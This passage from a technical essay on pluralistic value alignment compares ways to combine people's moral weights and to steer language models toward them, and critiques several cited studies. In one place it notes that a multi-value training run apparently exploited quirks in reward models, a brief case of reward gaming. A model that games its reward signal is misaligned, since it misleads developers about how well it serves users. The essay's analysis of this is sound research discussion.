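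- Fit a more flexible model, such as a short decision tree, and compare its predictions on new answers. In earlier simulations by Keswani and colleagues, a linear model kept making a fairly large share of errors when the simulated people used decision trees. If the tree does no better than the weights, the remaining errors are probably noise or something that neither model includes.

When a check fails, the developer should first try rescaling the rewards, then add an exception that can be stated in words. If neither helps, the system shouldn't present the weights to the person as a description of their morality, though it may still use them for prompts where they predict well.

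All these checks can miss equal treatment and similar priorities, which may not produce any errors. To find them, the developer has to show people many answers at once, such as the model's advice about fathers next to its advice about mothers, and ask whether anything in the pattern bothers them.

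## Setting weights for a population

A chat assistant can use each user's own weights, so a developer doesn't always have to combine different people's weights. But new users need a default, and some rules apply to everyone, such as those for allocating donor hearts or moderating a forum. In those cases, a developer can know everyone's weights exactly and still not know which policy to choose.

### Weights, scores and rankings

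Suppose half the people in a population give care a weight of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, with loyalty getting the rest. They score the responses in the father's case as follows:

| Response | Care weight 0.9 | Care weight 0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell the sister | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| B: keep the secret | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| C: give the father until Friday | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

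The average care weight is 0.5, and at that weight response C, the Friday deadline, wins even though it is everyone's second choice. Averaging the scores instead of the weights gives the same result. But if each person votes for their favourite response, A and B tie and C gets no votes.

Rankings alone can't separate the three responses, because a majority vote between any two of them ends in a draw. C has the highest average only because of the sizes of the gaps between scores. Compared with A, C scores 0.23 points lower for each person in one half of the population and 0.33 points higher for each person in the other half. A developer who relies on the average therefore assumes that a point means the same to both halves.

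Majority votes on people's rankings also give a narrow majority more power than averaging everyone's weights does. If 51% of people weigh care at 0.9, telling the sister wins every majority vote. With average weights, the Friday deadline wins until more than 59% of people weigh care that highly.

### Averaging and the scale of each person's weights

The case for averaging is that it maximises total welfare, if a person's weighted reward measures how good a response is from that person's point of view. For n people with weights w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ⁿ⁾ and average weights w̄,

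$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} w^{(k)\top} r(x,y) = n\,\bar{w}^{\top} r(x,y)$$

so the response that scores highest at the average weights also has the highest total across people.

This argument works only if everyone's weights are on the same scale. Tripling all of one person's weights leaves that person's ranking unchanged but makes them count three times as much in the sum. In their heart transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues fix the scale in two ways, by making either the weights or their squares sum to 1. The two are equivalent for one person, since each can be converted into the other, but they can lead to different decisions for a group.

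Suppose one person has a care weight of 0.9 and four others have 0.5. If each person's weights sum to 1, the average care weight is 0.58 and the assistant advises telling the sister. If the squares sum to 1 instead, the first person's weights become 0.99 and 0.11, and the others' become 0.71 and 0.71. After the averages are rescaled to sum to 1, the care weight is 0.565, just below the threshold of 0.571, so the assistant advises the Friday deadline. Making the squares sum to 1 gives more influence to people with balanced priorities.

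A developer could also rescale each person's scores so that their worst response gets a 0 and their best a 1. The four balanced people find the responses almost equally good, with scores from 0.55 to 0.60, but this method stretches that 0.05 gap to the full scale. The deadline then beats telling the sister by 4.59 to 1.00, although it lost by 3.00 to 3.03 on the original scores.

Making each person's weights sum to 1 is probably the best default, because it is simple and gives nobody extra influence for their style of answering. It still assumes that everyone cares equally about the listed values taken together, which is wrong for someone who cares mainly about honesty when the list has only care and loyalty. Averaging the raw output of a Bradley–Terry fit would be worse. In the earlier example with twenty questions, reversing 14% of the answers shortened the weight vector by 43%, so a person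 who answers consistently would have about 1.7 times the influence of an equally committed person who answers less consistently.

Zilberstein and colleagues combined their participants' weights to maximise total welfare, then searched for the heart allocation policy that scored best under the combined weights. The current US policy achieved 66% of the score possible with perfect hindsight, and their policy achieved 95%. They used the same weights to choose their policy and to score both policies, so these figures can't show that adding up welfare was the right way to combine the participants' weights. The figures do show that the optimisation worked and that current policy departs from the participants' priorities.

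In the study, Zilberstein and colleagues also argue for keeping to weighted sums. They prove that if people can have any preferences in which more of an objective is never worse, finding the best outcome for just two people can take an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

### The sum or the product

Maximising a total can leave some people with very little. If the Friday deadline scored 0.5 on both values, everyone would give it 0.50. Telling the sister would have a higher average, 0.55, but half the population would give it 0.83 and the other half 0.27. One alternative is to multiply people's scores instead of adding them. The deadline would then score higher, with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 against 0.83 × 0.27 = 0.22 for telling the sister.

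For groups g that make up shares b of the population and have utilities u, the two rules are

$$\text{sum} = \sum_g b_g\,u_g(y), \qquad \text{product} = \prod_g u_g(y)^{\,b_g}$$

The second one, which economists call the Nash product, comes from bargaining theory. Maximizing it is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone whose utility is low.

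Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people find it more intuitive to choose a compromise by the sum or the product of the groups' benefits. Participants chose the best compromise from three health department proposals, each with different benefits for three equally large groups. The benefits were cheaper medical visits, shorter waits, shorter journeys or longer lives. For example, one proposal might save two groups $101 a visit and the third $1, while another saves every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153) and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

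The rules often agree. When every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, they chose different proposals in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios. When benefits were drawn at random between 1 and 101, they disagreed about 17% of the time. When the rules disagreed, people strongly preferred the proposal with the larger product. Language models' judgments differed from people's in important ways, so developers shouldn't use a model's judgments in place of the public's on this question.

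The study may have favored the product by showing some participants each proposal as a box whose volume was the product of its three benefits. Others saw a bar chart, both the box and the bar chart, or only text, with 102 participants in each condition. It is also unclear how far the result applies to moral disagreement. Someone who would divide savings evenly may not want to compromise between keeping a promise and protecting a child.

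One technical advantage of the product is that tripling one person's scores triples it for every response, so their ranking stays the same. But the scores need a meaningful zero. If every group saved an extra $100 under both proposals, the products would be about 4.1 million and 3.4 million, and the first proposal would win instead. In bargaining, zero is what each side gets if they fail to agree. For a shared assistant, the closest equivalent may be the score each person gives to the reference model's usual answer. The product also doesn't work when scores can be negative, as with value rewards that run from −1 to 1.

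### Finding weights close to everyone's own

A developer can also look for shared weights that differ as little as possible from those people already have. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, do this with a family of distance measures. They apply it to comparisons between pairs of values. Applied to weights, the method finds the shared weights s that minimise

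$$U_p(s) = \Big[\sum_k \sum_i a_k\,\big|\,w^{(k)}_i - s_i\,\big|^{\,p}\Big]^{1/p}$$

where aₖ is the influence of person k. Statisticians call this ℓp-regression. The number p, which is at least 1, sets how much large distances count. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the solution at p = 1 utilitarian, because it suits the majority. As p grows without limit, only the person furthest from the shared weights matters, and they call that solution egalitarian.

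Suppose nine people have a care weight of 0.7 and one has 0.1:

| p | Shared care weight | Winning response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | A: tell the sister |
| 2 | 0.64 | A: tell the sister |
| 3 | 0.55 | C: give the father until Friday |
| 10 | 0.44 | C: give the father until Friday |
| no limit | 0.40 | B: keep the secret |

The last row is a strange result for an egalitarian rule, because nine of the ten people like B least. Those nine give B a score of 0.41, whereas all ten give the Friday deadline 0.60. A care weight of 0.4 is equally far from everyone's own weight, but people are affected by the response rather than the weight itself. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off person should therefore compare people's scores for the responses, not their distances from the shared weights.

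The label "utilitarian" for p = 1 can also mislead, because the solution at p = 1 is the median weight, while the mean, the solution at p = 2, maximises the total weighted reward. For the population divided between 0.9 and 0.1, p = 1 gives no single answer, because every care weight from 0.1 to 0.9 has the same total distance.

Lera-Leri and colleagues also point out that the influences aₖ drop out of the formula in the egalitarian limit. One person then has as much effect as nine who agree with one another. A developer may want this for a persecuted minority, but it also lets one careless respondent move the result.

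Lera-Leri and colleagues also allow for people interpreting the same value differently, in the 2022 paper and in *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024). Their example is respect at a funeral, which calls for black clothes in some cultures and white in others. They combine people's interpretations in one step and their priorities in another, which can lose information. Suppose one person thinks that telling the sister is loyal (0.9) and gives loyalty a weight of 0.9, while another thinks it is disloyal (0.1) and gives loyalty a weight of 0.1. Loyalty adds 0.81 to the first person's score for telling her and 0.01 to the second's, an average of 0.41. If the developer averages the interpretations and the weights separately, loyalty adds only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

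### Letting people refuse an agreement

A single set of shared weights may suit nobody. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let several agreements form and allow people to stay out of those that ask too much of them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each person supplies their weights, their judgments of each option on each value, and a limit on how far apart they can be from someone they make an agreement with.
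2. The program links two people if the distance between them is within both their limits.
3. Each person's position moves a little towards those of the people they are linked to and a little back towards where it started. The pull back is strongest on the values that the person weighs most heavily.
4. The program removes links that now exceed a limit, adds new ones, and repeats the process until each linked group shares one position.

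In the population divided between 0.9 and 0.1, moderate limits would produce two groups that keep their original weights.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tried this on 876 people from a Dutch municipality who had rated six energy policies, and compared the results with ℓp-regression. They took the limits from the distances between participants. When the limit was the median distance, eight groups formed. A tighter limit gave 45 groups, many with a single member, and the loosest put everyone in one group. The eight groups' preferences differed a lot. One group ranked the policy of becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands first, and another ranked it last.

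The median limit left far fewer people with weights very unlike their own than the utilitarian version of ℓp-regression did. The egalitarian version kept people's outcomes on the judgments of the options closer together, but made them worse for most people. A second test used survey data from 36 European countries about religion, divorce and same-sex parents. There, the median limit produced two groups, one mainly Western European and the other mainly Eastern European but also including Italy and Portugal.

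The improvement over a single agreement is partly automatic, because shared weights fit people better as the groups get smaller, and fit perfectly when each group has one person. The participants never stated a limit on how far they would move, so the tests don't show what real people would refuse. The program compares people's current positions rather than their original ones, so after several small moves someone could end up further from their starting point than they had agreed to go.

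Several agreements are useful only if the decision can differ between groups. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas. If it needs one policy for everyone, it still has to choose among the eight groups.

### Groups with their own weights

The algorithm of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also gives each group its own weights, but it learns them from people's choices between options instead of starting with known weights. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best reproduce that person's choices, refits each group's weights to its members' choices, and repeats. Each value's reward function is the same for all groups.

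Two measures guide the number of groups. *Representativeness* is the share of comparisons that a group's weights order in the same way as its members do, averaged over everyone. *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. More groups usually raise the first and lower the second. The algorithm looks for the solution with the lowest value of

$$\frac{1 - \text{representativeness}}{1 + \text{conciseness}}$$

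In the simulated firefighting world, 15 agents had five different sets of weights between them. The algorithm usually found four groups, with a representativeness of 0.968. In the driving world, where 28 agents had 14 sets of weights, it found between four and six groups, with a representativeness of 0.908. So a few groups can represent a larger number of moralities with a modest loss of accuracy, at least when the agents add up values and agree on what those values mean.

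The groups were not very distinct. The two most similar groups disagreed on only about 5% of comparisons in the firefighting world and 4% in the driving world, and sometimes two groups' different weights led to the same behaviour. A developer should be cautious about calling such groups separate moral communities.

Setting weights by group also doesn't settle whose weights to use when a decision affects people from more than one group. The user who asks about the father may belong to a group that puts loyalty first, and the sister to one that puts care first. Using the user's weights is reasonable for private advice, but the sister and her children bear much of the risk.

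### Voting on responses

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) keeps each person's weights separate and combines only their rankings. The assistant drafts several responses, a jury of reward functions, each fitted to one person, ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. This avoids the problem of scale but discards information about how strongly each juror prefers one response to another.

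The developer has to choose a voting rule. Freedman compares four:

- *Plurality*: the response with the most first choices wins.
- *Instant runoff*: the response with the fewest first choices drops out, its votes pass to those jurors' next choices, and the process repeats.
- *Borda count*: a response earns points for its position on each ballot.
- *Copeland's method*: the response that wins the most head-to-head majority votes is chosen.

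Voting rules differ in how they treat a response that many people accept but few like best. Suppose 40% of jurors have a care weight of 0.9, 40% have 0.1, and 20% have 0.5. The Friday deadline is the first choice of only 20%, so it loses under plurality and is eliminated first in an instant runoff, which leaves telling the sister and keeping the secret tied. But it beats each of them 60% to 40% head to head, so it wins under Copeland's method, and it also has the most Borda points.

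Freedman's main choice is instant runoff, because language models tend to produce several versions of the same answer. Under plurality, two wordings of "tell the sister" could split its supporters' votes and let "keep the secret" win. With instant runoff, adding a near-copy doesn't change the outcome. Freedman also cites a proof that standard training on pooled human ratings amounts to a Borda count, so developers who train a single reward on everyone's ratings are already using a voting rule.

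To test the system, Freedman simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. No real people took part, and Freedman set the jurors' weights by hand, without historical data. The weights cover the six foundations of the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Each century has two camps. Traditionalists make up three quarters of the 16th-century jurors, with average weights of 1.2 on authority and purity and −1.0 on equality. Progressives make up 70% of the 21st-century jurors, with average weights of 1.2 on care and equality and −0.6 on purity.

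An AI model wrote the responses, and two separate copies of it scored each one from −2 to 2 on every foundation. Each simulated juror then answered 20 comparisons, and Freedman fitted weights to the answers. On new questions, the fitted weights ranked pairs of responses the same way as the juror's true weights 91% of the time for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st, compared with 50% for guessing. Twenty answers are therefore enough under two favourable conditions that real people would not meet. The jurors chose using the formula that the fit assumes, and they based their choices on the same scores that the fit used.

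Juries of 30 then voted on three questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed on the winner in seven of nine cases. When ten jurors came from each century, the rules agreed in one of three. The question on women's rights was whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. With the mixed jury, plurality and instant runoff most often selected a response that says no, because heaven set man over woman. Borda and Copeland most often selected one that says women have earned the vote through their work in the war.

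This is probably because the 16th-century jurors rank the responses similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, so their first choices go to one response while the other jurors' first choices are divided. Three questions are too few to establish how often this would happen in practice, but they show that the voting rule can matter most when a population's members disagree deeply, which is also when one is most needed.

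### Keeping up with changing values

Freedman's larger aim is to prevent *value lock-in*, in which an AI system keeps applying the values of the time when it was trained. Freedman proposes keeping the value rewards fixed and regularly recruiting new jurors, which is easy because each juror adds only a short list of weights. In each period, N new people join the jury, and those who joined ω or more periods ago leave.

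Let δ be the most that the population's weights can shift in one period. Freedman measures the shift as the average distance that people's weight vectors would have to move, after scaling each to length 1, to turn one period's population into the next. Jurors who joined j periods ago are then out of date by at most jδ. Averaging over the whole jury gives

$$\text{lag} \le \frac{1}{\omega}\sum_{j=0}^{\omega-1} j\,\delta = \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

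With a window of five periods and a shift of at most 0.02 per period, the lag is at most 0.04. The total gap between the jury and the population can be larger, because the fitted weights may contain errors and a limited number of jurors may not represent the population. A longer window reduces the sampling error but increases the lag.

The bound is useful for planning, but δ is hard to know in advance, and any estimate based on years of stable public opinion would be wrong if opinion changed suddenly. Even a small lag can produce the wrong winner if opinion is close to a threshold. If people begin to care about something that none of the value rewards measures, the developer has to add a reward function.

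### Unanimity and weights that change with context

It seems reasonable to require any method to rank one response above another if everyone thinks the first is better. Social choice theorists call this the *weak Pareto principle*. Adding scores satisfies it as long as each person's scores have the same weight for every response, because the difference between the two totals is then a sum of positive numbers.

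Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, show that the principle can fail when a theory's influence on each action depends separately on the context. Each moral theory they combine has an influence equal to its *credence*, here the share of people who support it. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either a stock of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right one. Act utilitarianism, which judges every action by its consequences, has a credence of 0.6. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows a rule where one exists and otherwise judges by consequences, has a credence of 0.4.

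The robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil divide a theory's credence by 10 wherever it relies on forecasts, then rescale the credences to sum to 1. For the insulin, both theories rely on forecasts, so rescaling restores the original credences. For the patient, the two-level theory can follow a rule about saving lives instead of relying on forecasts, so it gains influence.

| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
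|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism: score | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism: score | 4 | 3 |
| Act utilitarianism: credence | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism: credence | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Total | 2.20 | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the robot goes to the right one. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods, including the standard method of adding scores weighted by credence, when the context can change the credences freely for each action.

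They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within the parts of a dataset reverses in the whole. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. They think the reversal shows the limits of methods that ignore context, rather than a defect.

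The comparison is less convincing for a developer, because the reversal depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. If the two-level theory's scores were 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, the left room would still be one point better under that theory, but the totals would be 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. In the original example, the right room had the higher total because it gave more influence to a theory whose scores happen to be higher.

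It is therefore safer to let people's influence vary with the prompt but not with the response. If a forecast about one response is unreliable, the developer can correct that response's score without changing anyone's influence.

### Who counts, and what counting can settle

All of these methods take the population as given. For the father's case, a developer could count the assistant's users, the residents of the countries where it operates, or the people whom the advice affects. With average weights, the advice changes once 59% of people put care first, so the choice of population can decide the outcome. In the European comparison, each country counts once, whatever its size. Counting users is easiest, but it leaves out non-users affected by the assistant's advice, including children too young to answer questions. For a policy that binds everyone, it seems fairer to count whoever has to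 live with it and to appoint someone to speak for those who can't answer. Freedman warns that the choice of jurors, questions and voting rule can favour some people's values, and that the process may hide this by appearing democratic.

People disagree about whether counting views can settle a moral question, even when the right population is counted. Defenders of counting can say that some set of values will govern a shared assistant, and that if nobody counts, it will be the developer's, though the developer has no special moral authority over the public. Counting also gives people who lose a reason to accept the result, since their views had the same chance as anyone else's. It may also improve accuracy, because if most people judge a question correctly more often than not and make their mistakes independently, a large majority is very likely to be right.

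Opponents can reply that people in the same society often make the same mistakes. Freedman's simulated 16th-century and 20th-century juries both vote to have the state punish witches, under all four voting rules. Freedman invented the jurors, so the result isn't evidence about either century, but it illustrates how a fair procedure can produce a terrible answer. Moral reformers also usually begin as a minority, so a system that always follows the majority will reject their views until most people share them.

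Much of what changed between the witch trials and today was people's factual beliefs about whether witches exist and harm people. In the witchcraft vote, a juror with only six value weights can't express those beliefs. Before counting votes on a question like this, a developer should find out whether people disagree about values or about facts, because a vote can't settle a factual dispute the way evidence can.

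Counting votes seems a good way to decide how a shared system should act while people disagree, but it is a much weaker reason to tell a particular user that the majority's answer is morally right. A developer may also want to exclude some questions from the vote, for example by never letting the assistant recommend leaving a child in danger, whatever the combined weights favour. The developer then has to defend that limit with moral arguments, because it is meant to hold even when the majority opposes it.

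## Making a model act on the weights, and checking the result

After choosing weights for a user or a population, a developer has to make a model's responses follow them. The direct method is to train the model on the weighted reward, but this requires a separate run for every set of weights. To avoid this, developers also pick among several responses from an unchanged model, train one model per value and merge them, or describe the person's values in the prompt. None of these shortcuts matches the weighted reward exactly, and published tests rarely show whether the responses suit the person whose weights were used.

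### Training on the weighted reward

A population that shares one set of weights needs only one training run, so this is the natural method for rules that apply to everyone. Individual users may need many more runs, because each different set of weights needs its own. With six values and weights in steps of 0.1 that sum to 1, there are 3,003 possible sets.

Training also becomes less reliable with more values, because the rewards can push the model in opposite directions. For comparison, *VC-Soup* tests a closely related method based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable, without a separate reward function. To cover several values, the developer adds weighted training losses instead of weighted rewards. The resulting model scored competitively on reward models but did badly when GPT-4 compared its answers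 with those of a merged model. One suggested explanation is that the training exploited quirks in the reward models. A developer who checks a model only with reward functions can miss this problem.

### Choosing among sampled responses

The developer can also leave the model unchanged, sample several responses to the user's prompt, and show the user the one with the highest weighted reward. For the user with a care weight of 0.7, telling the sister scores highest. If the model recommends telling her 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of five sampled responses recommends it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty samples, the chance is 88%. Choosing the number of samples is therefore much like choosing β, because more samples move the chosen response further from what the model would normally say.

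A new user needs only new weights, but the developer has to generate and score extra responses for every question. The method also can't find a response that the model almost never gives, and a larger sample is more likely to include a response with a mistakenly high score.

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, choose among existing replies in a different way. The user's profile is a list of target levels tᵢ, one for each value. A language model sees the replies to a question side by side, together with the definition of one value and five similar examples with known scores. It writes a short reason and then scores each reply. After repeating this for every value, the system picks the reply whose scores sᵢ are closest to the targets:

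$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \sum_i \big(s_i(y) - t_i\big)^2$$

This rule penalises a reply for exceeding a target. If a user asks for 0.6 on both care and loyalty, the rule selects the Friday deadline over a response that scores 0.9 on both, even though the higher-scoring response would win at any positive weights. The rule also treats indifference to a value as opposition to it. Someone who cares little about loyalty and gets a target of 0.1 will receive the most disloyal reply available, when they probably wanted one chosen on other grounds. A moral profile therefore shouldn't be used as a list of targets for this method.

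Adams and colleagues tested it on 336 questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus, each with at least two chatbot replies. Over 60 sampled sets of targets, the method picked the right reply 58.1% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter model and 58.9% with a 70-billion-parameter model. Describing the targets in a prompt instead gave 55.1% and 54.8%, respectively. Guessing between two replies would give 50%, so these are small gains.

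The larger model helped much more on a second dataset, which rates qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, raising accuracy from 59.0% to 68.4%. The moral labels may therefore be what limits the method. Adams and colleagues computed them from rules that three annotators wrote independently, and a reply gets 0.5 for loyalty when none of the three happened to think of loyalty. The researchers also constructed the target combinations of levels, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well the chosen replies fit real people.

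### Merging models trained on one value each

A third option is to train one model for each value and combine their parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. If θ_ref stands for the parameters of the reference model and θᵢ for those of the model trained on value i, the merged model has

$$\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

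where λᵢ is the *merging weight* of value i. Six values need six training runs, after which any number of users can have their own merged model.

A merging weight isn't quite a weight on a reward. Suppose each single-value model is the exact solution for its own reward, so that log πᵢ equals log π_ref + rᵢ/β plus a constant. Mixing the log-probabilities of whole responses then gives

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\log \pi_i - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \lambda_i\, r_i + \text{constant}$$

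which is the best policy for a weighted reward with weights λᵢ. Merging mixes parameters instead, and a network's log-probabilities don't change in proportion to its parameters. The two operations roughly agree when training has changed the parameters very little. Otherwise, a merging weight of 0.7 on care can have more or less effect than a weight of 0.7 on the care reward.

In practice, the main problem is interference between the single-value models. These are reward-model scores from *VC-Soup* for a model with 7 billion parameters:

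| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Trained on helpfulness | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Trained on harmlessness | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| The two merged | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Merged after filtering the training data | 2.20 | 0.57 |

To reduce the interference, Xu and colleagues train the model for a second value with a penalty on statistical dependence between its parameter changes and those for the first. In their experiment, ordinary merging scored −0.14 for helpfulness and 0.10 for harmlessness, and adding the penalty raised the scores to 1.56 and 0.52. When they also dropped the usual requirement that merging weights sum to 1, the scores rose to 1.66 and 0.61. By the formula for log-probabilities, merging weights of 1 and 1 would apply both rewards at full strength, rather than the half strength given by 0.5 and 0.5.

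The filter in *VC-Soup* works on the training data. Let gᵢ be the lead of the preferred response over the rejected one on value i, in standard deviations. The consistency of the pair is

$$\mathrm{VC} = \frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sqrt{N}\,\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}$$

It is 1 when the preferred response leads by the same amount on all N values, and 0 when its gains and losses cancel. With two values, a threshold of 0.7 keeps almost only pairs where the preferred response is better on both. Models trained on such pairs change their parameters in similar directions, and merging them does less damage. Decorrelation also helps, even though it makes the changes less similar, so similarity between parameter changes can't fully explain interference.

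For moral dilemmas, the filter discards the most useful examples. In the father's case, if care and loyalty scores have the same standard deviation, a preference for telling the sister over keeping the secret has a consistency of 0, and a preference for the Friday deadline over either has a consistency of 0.14. None of these pairs passes a threshold of 0.7. Training on the remaining pairs can make a model both more caring and more loyal, but gives it little information about how to choose between care and loyalty.

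In the published scores, filtering with a threshold of 0.7 narrows the gap between the two single-value models from 3.99 points to 0.85 on helpfulness and from 3.67 to 0.59 on harmlessness. With the filter, the merged models are better overall but offer a narrower range of priorities. That suits most users of a chat assistant, but not those whose moral values are furthest from the average.

With honesty as a third value, the filtered and merged model scored 2.62 for helpfulness, 0.11 for harmlessness and 4.44 for honesty. Training on weighted losses gave 1.78, 0.46 and 2.04, so merging was better on helpfulness and honesty but worse on harmlessness. *VC-Soup* ranks the methods by their average over the three values, but honesty scores ranged from −14.4 to 4.4, so they dominate that average.

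### Combining the answers of five models

Dognin and colleagues merge answers instead of parameters. Their system has three stages:

1. Five copies of a chat model, each trained on one value reward, answer the user's question.
2. A sixth model, the *aggregator*, receives the question, the five answers and a moral profile.
3. The aggregator writes a single answer for the user.

In the father's case, the care model might recommend telling the sister, while the loyalty model might recommend keeping the secret. If the profile gives both care and loyalty high weights, the aggregator could propose something like the Friday deadline.

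Dognin and colleagues trained the aggregator on about 91,000 examples from the Moral Integrity Corpus to reproduce a reference answer word by word. The training used no weighted reward. The profile is one more input, and it affects the answer only to the extent that it helped predict the reference answers, so a higher number for loyalty doesn't necessarily produce a more loyal answer.

Dognin and colleagues used ROUGE scores to measure how much the system's answers overlapped with the reference answers. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. The system generally scored higher than the original chat model and two Llama 2 models whose prompts defined the values and gave examples. They conclude that, of these models, the system aligns best with human values.

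ROUGE can't support that conclusion. If the reference answer is "You should tell your sister", then "You should not tell your sister" gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.91 out of 1. "Let her know about his drinking" gives the right advice and scores 0.

The comparison also favoured the aggregator because only the aggregator had trained on the corpus's answers and could learn their length and style. When Dognin and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model to combine the five single-value answers, it scored lowest of all, below the same model without those answers. The aggregator's lead therefore probably comes mostly from training on the corpus's answers, not from the five value models. Dognin and colleagues report no run with the profile removed or replaced, which would have shown whether it made any difference.

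It is also unclear whose profiles these are. Dognin and colleagues say that the profiles come from the corpus, but not which data they used. They could have used the moral foundations that annotators ticked for each rule they wrote, or the short version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire that Ziems and colleagues had the annotators fill in. Only the questionnaire describes a person, but the ticks seem more likely to be the source, since Wu and colleagues use them as labels in the later version of the system.

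If the profiles consist of the values annotators tick, they change from one reply to the next. An annotator whose morality stays the same might tick care and loyalty for a rule about ending a relationship respectfully, then authority for a rule against breaking the law. Ticks for both care and loyalty also don't show which should take priority when they conflict, and the user with the sick father needs to know that.

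The ticks may even have inflated the scores. If the reference answers are the ones annotators wrote to fit their own rules, a tick for authority is a clue that the answer mentions laws or parents. An aggregator can use that clue to match more words while knowing nothing about the annotator. When a real user asks a new question, nobody has written a rule for it, so there are no ticks to enter.

If the profiles came from the questionnaire, they would at least describe people, but the test would still measure only shared wording. Either way, the experiment shows that a model trained on the corpus's answers writes similar answers, not that the system aligns with its users.

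### Writing the profile into the prompt

The easiest method is to put the profile in the prompt, which requires no training or reward functions. But nothing makes the model treat a number in its prompt as a weight, and some models barely react to such instructions. Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave six open models a moral questionnaire in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*. Three passed a check that their answers depended on what the questions said. When the prompt described someone who mainly values care and fairness, or mainly loyalty, authority and purity, these three models' answers moved strongly in the expected direction. Two of the other three hardly changed their answers.

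Russo and colleagues tried numerical weights. In their prompt, they describe a profile of 60 moral values, each with an importance between 0 and 1, and ask the model to judge by that profile whether someone's behaviour in a dilemma was acceptable. (In their main text, they describe shorter profiles, such as three values whose scores sum to 1.) They drew the profiles at random, according to how often people had mentioned each value when discussing similar topics. For each dilemma, they drew as many profiles as there were human judgments, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the model with the share from people.

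The average gap between the two shares was 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the best method without profiles, which pooled the verdicts of several models. In the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. Profiles built from the six moral foundations did not improve the results, which Russo and colleagues attribute to the foundations being too broad.

A model could do well on the divisive dilemmas without considering any values. In the most divisive group, between 50% and 60% of people took the majority's side, so a model that called the behaviour acceptable exactly half the time would miss the human share by 0 to 10 points, or about 5 on average. The same model would be off by about 25 points across all the dilemmas, so the overall figure is better evidence. The profiles apparently made the verdicts vary where people disagree but not where people agree.

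Even so, the test only compares the model with a group as a whole. If 60% of people find a behaviour acceptable, a model can match that share while assigning the wrong verdict to most individuals. The numbers in the profiles also measured only how often each value was mentioned, and nobody checked whether a person with a given profile would reach the verdict the model gave for it.

### Selecting the values that bear on the question

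*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) starts from the profiles of individual people. A representative sample of 959 Americans answered the 57-item version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which covers 19 values. From these, the researchers picked 152 profiles that were as different from one another as possible, eight with each value ranked first. They also had language models write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict, used most of them for training and tuning, and kept 132 for the final test. Each method responded to every test dilemma for every profile, producing 152 × 132 = 20,064 responses.

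For each dilemma, a language model rates the relevance ρᵥ of every value v as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by the user's centred score uᵥ, which is positive for values that the user rates above their own average:

$$s_v = u_v\,\rho_v$$

The two values with the highest products become the targets. In the father's case, suppose a user scores 1.4 for tradition, 1.2 for dependability (which includes loyalty to others), 0.9 for caring and −0.3 for personal security. If the relevance ratings are 0, 1, 1 and 0.5, the products are 0, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.15. The targets are then dependability and caring. Tradition is not a target, although it has the user's highest score, because its relevance is 0.

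This step accounts for the situation, which importance ratings leave out. But the prompt then omits the numbers. It lists both targets as values that the person strongly holds, along with up to two relevant values that they rate below their average. A user with 0.9 for dependability and 1.2 for caring would get the same two targets, though this user might well want the opposite advice. The method can tell the model to put caring above personal security, but when a person strongly holds two values, it can't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

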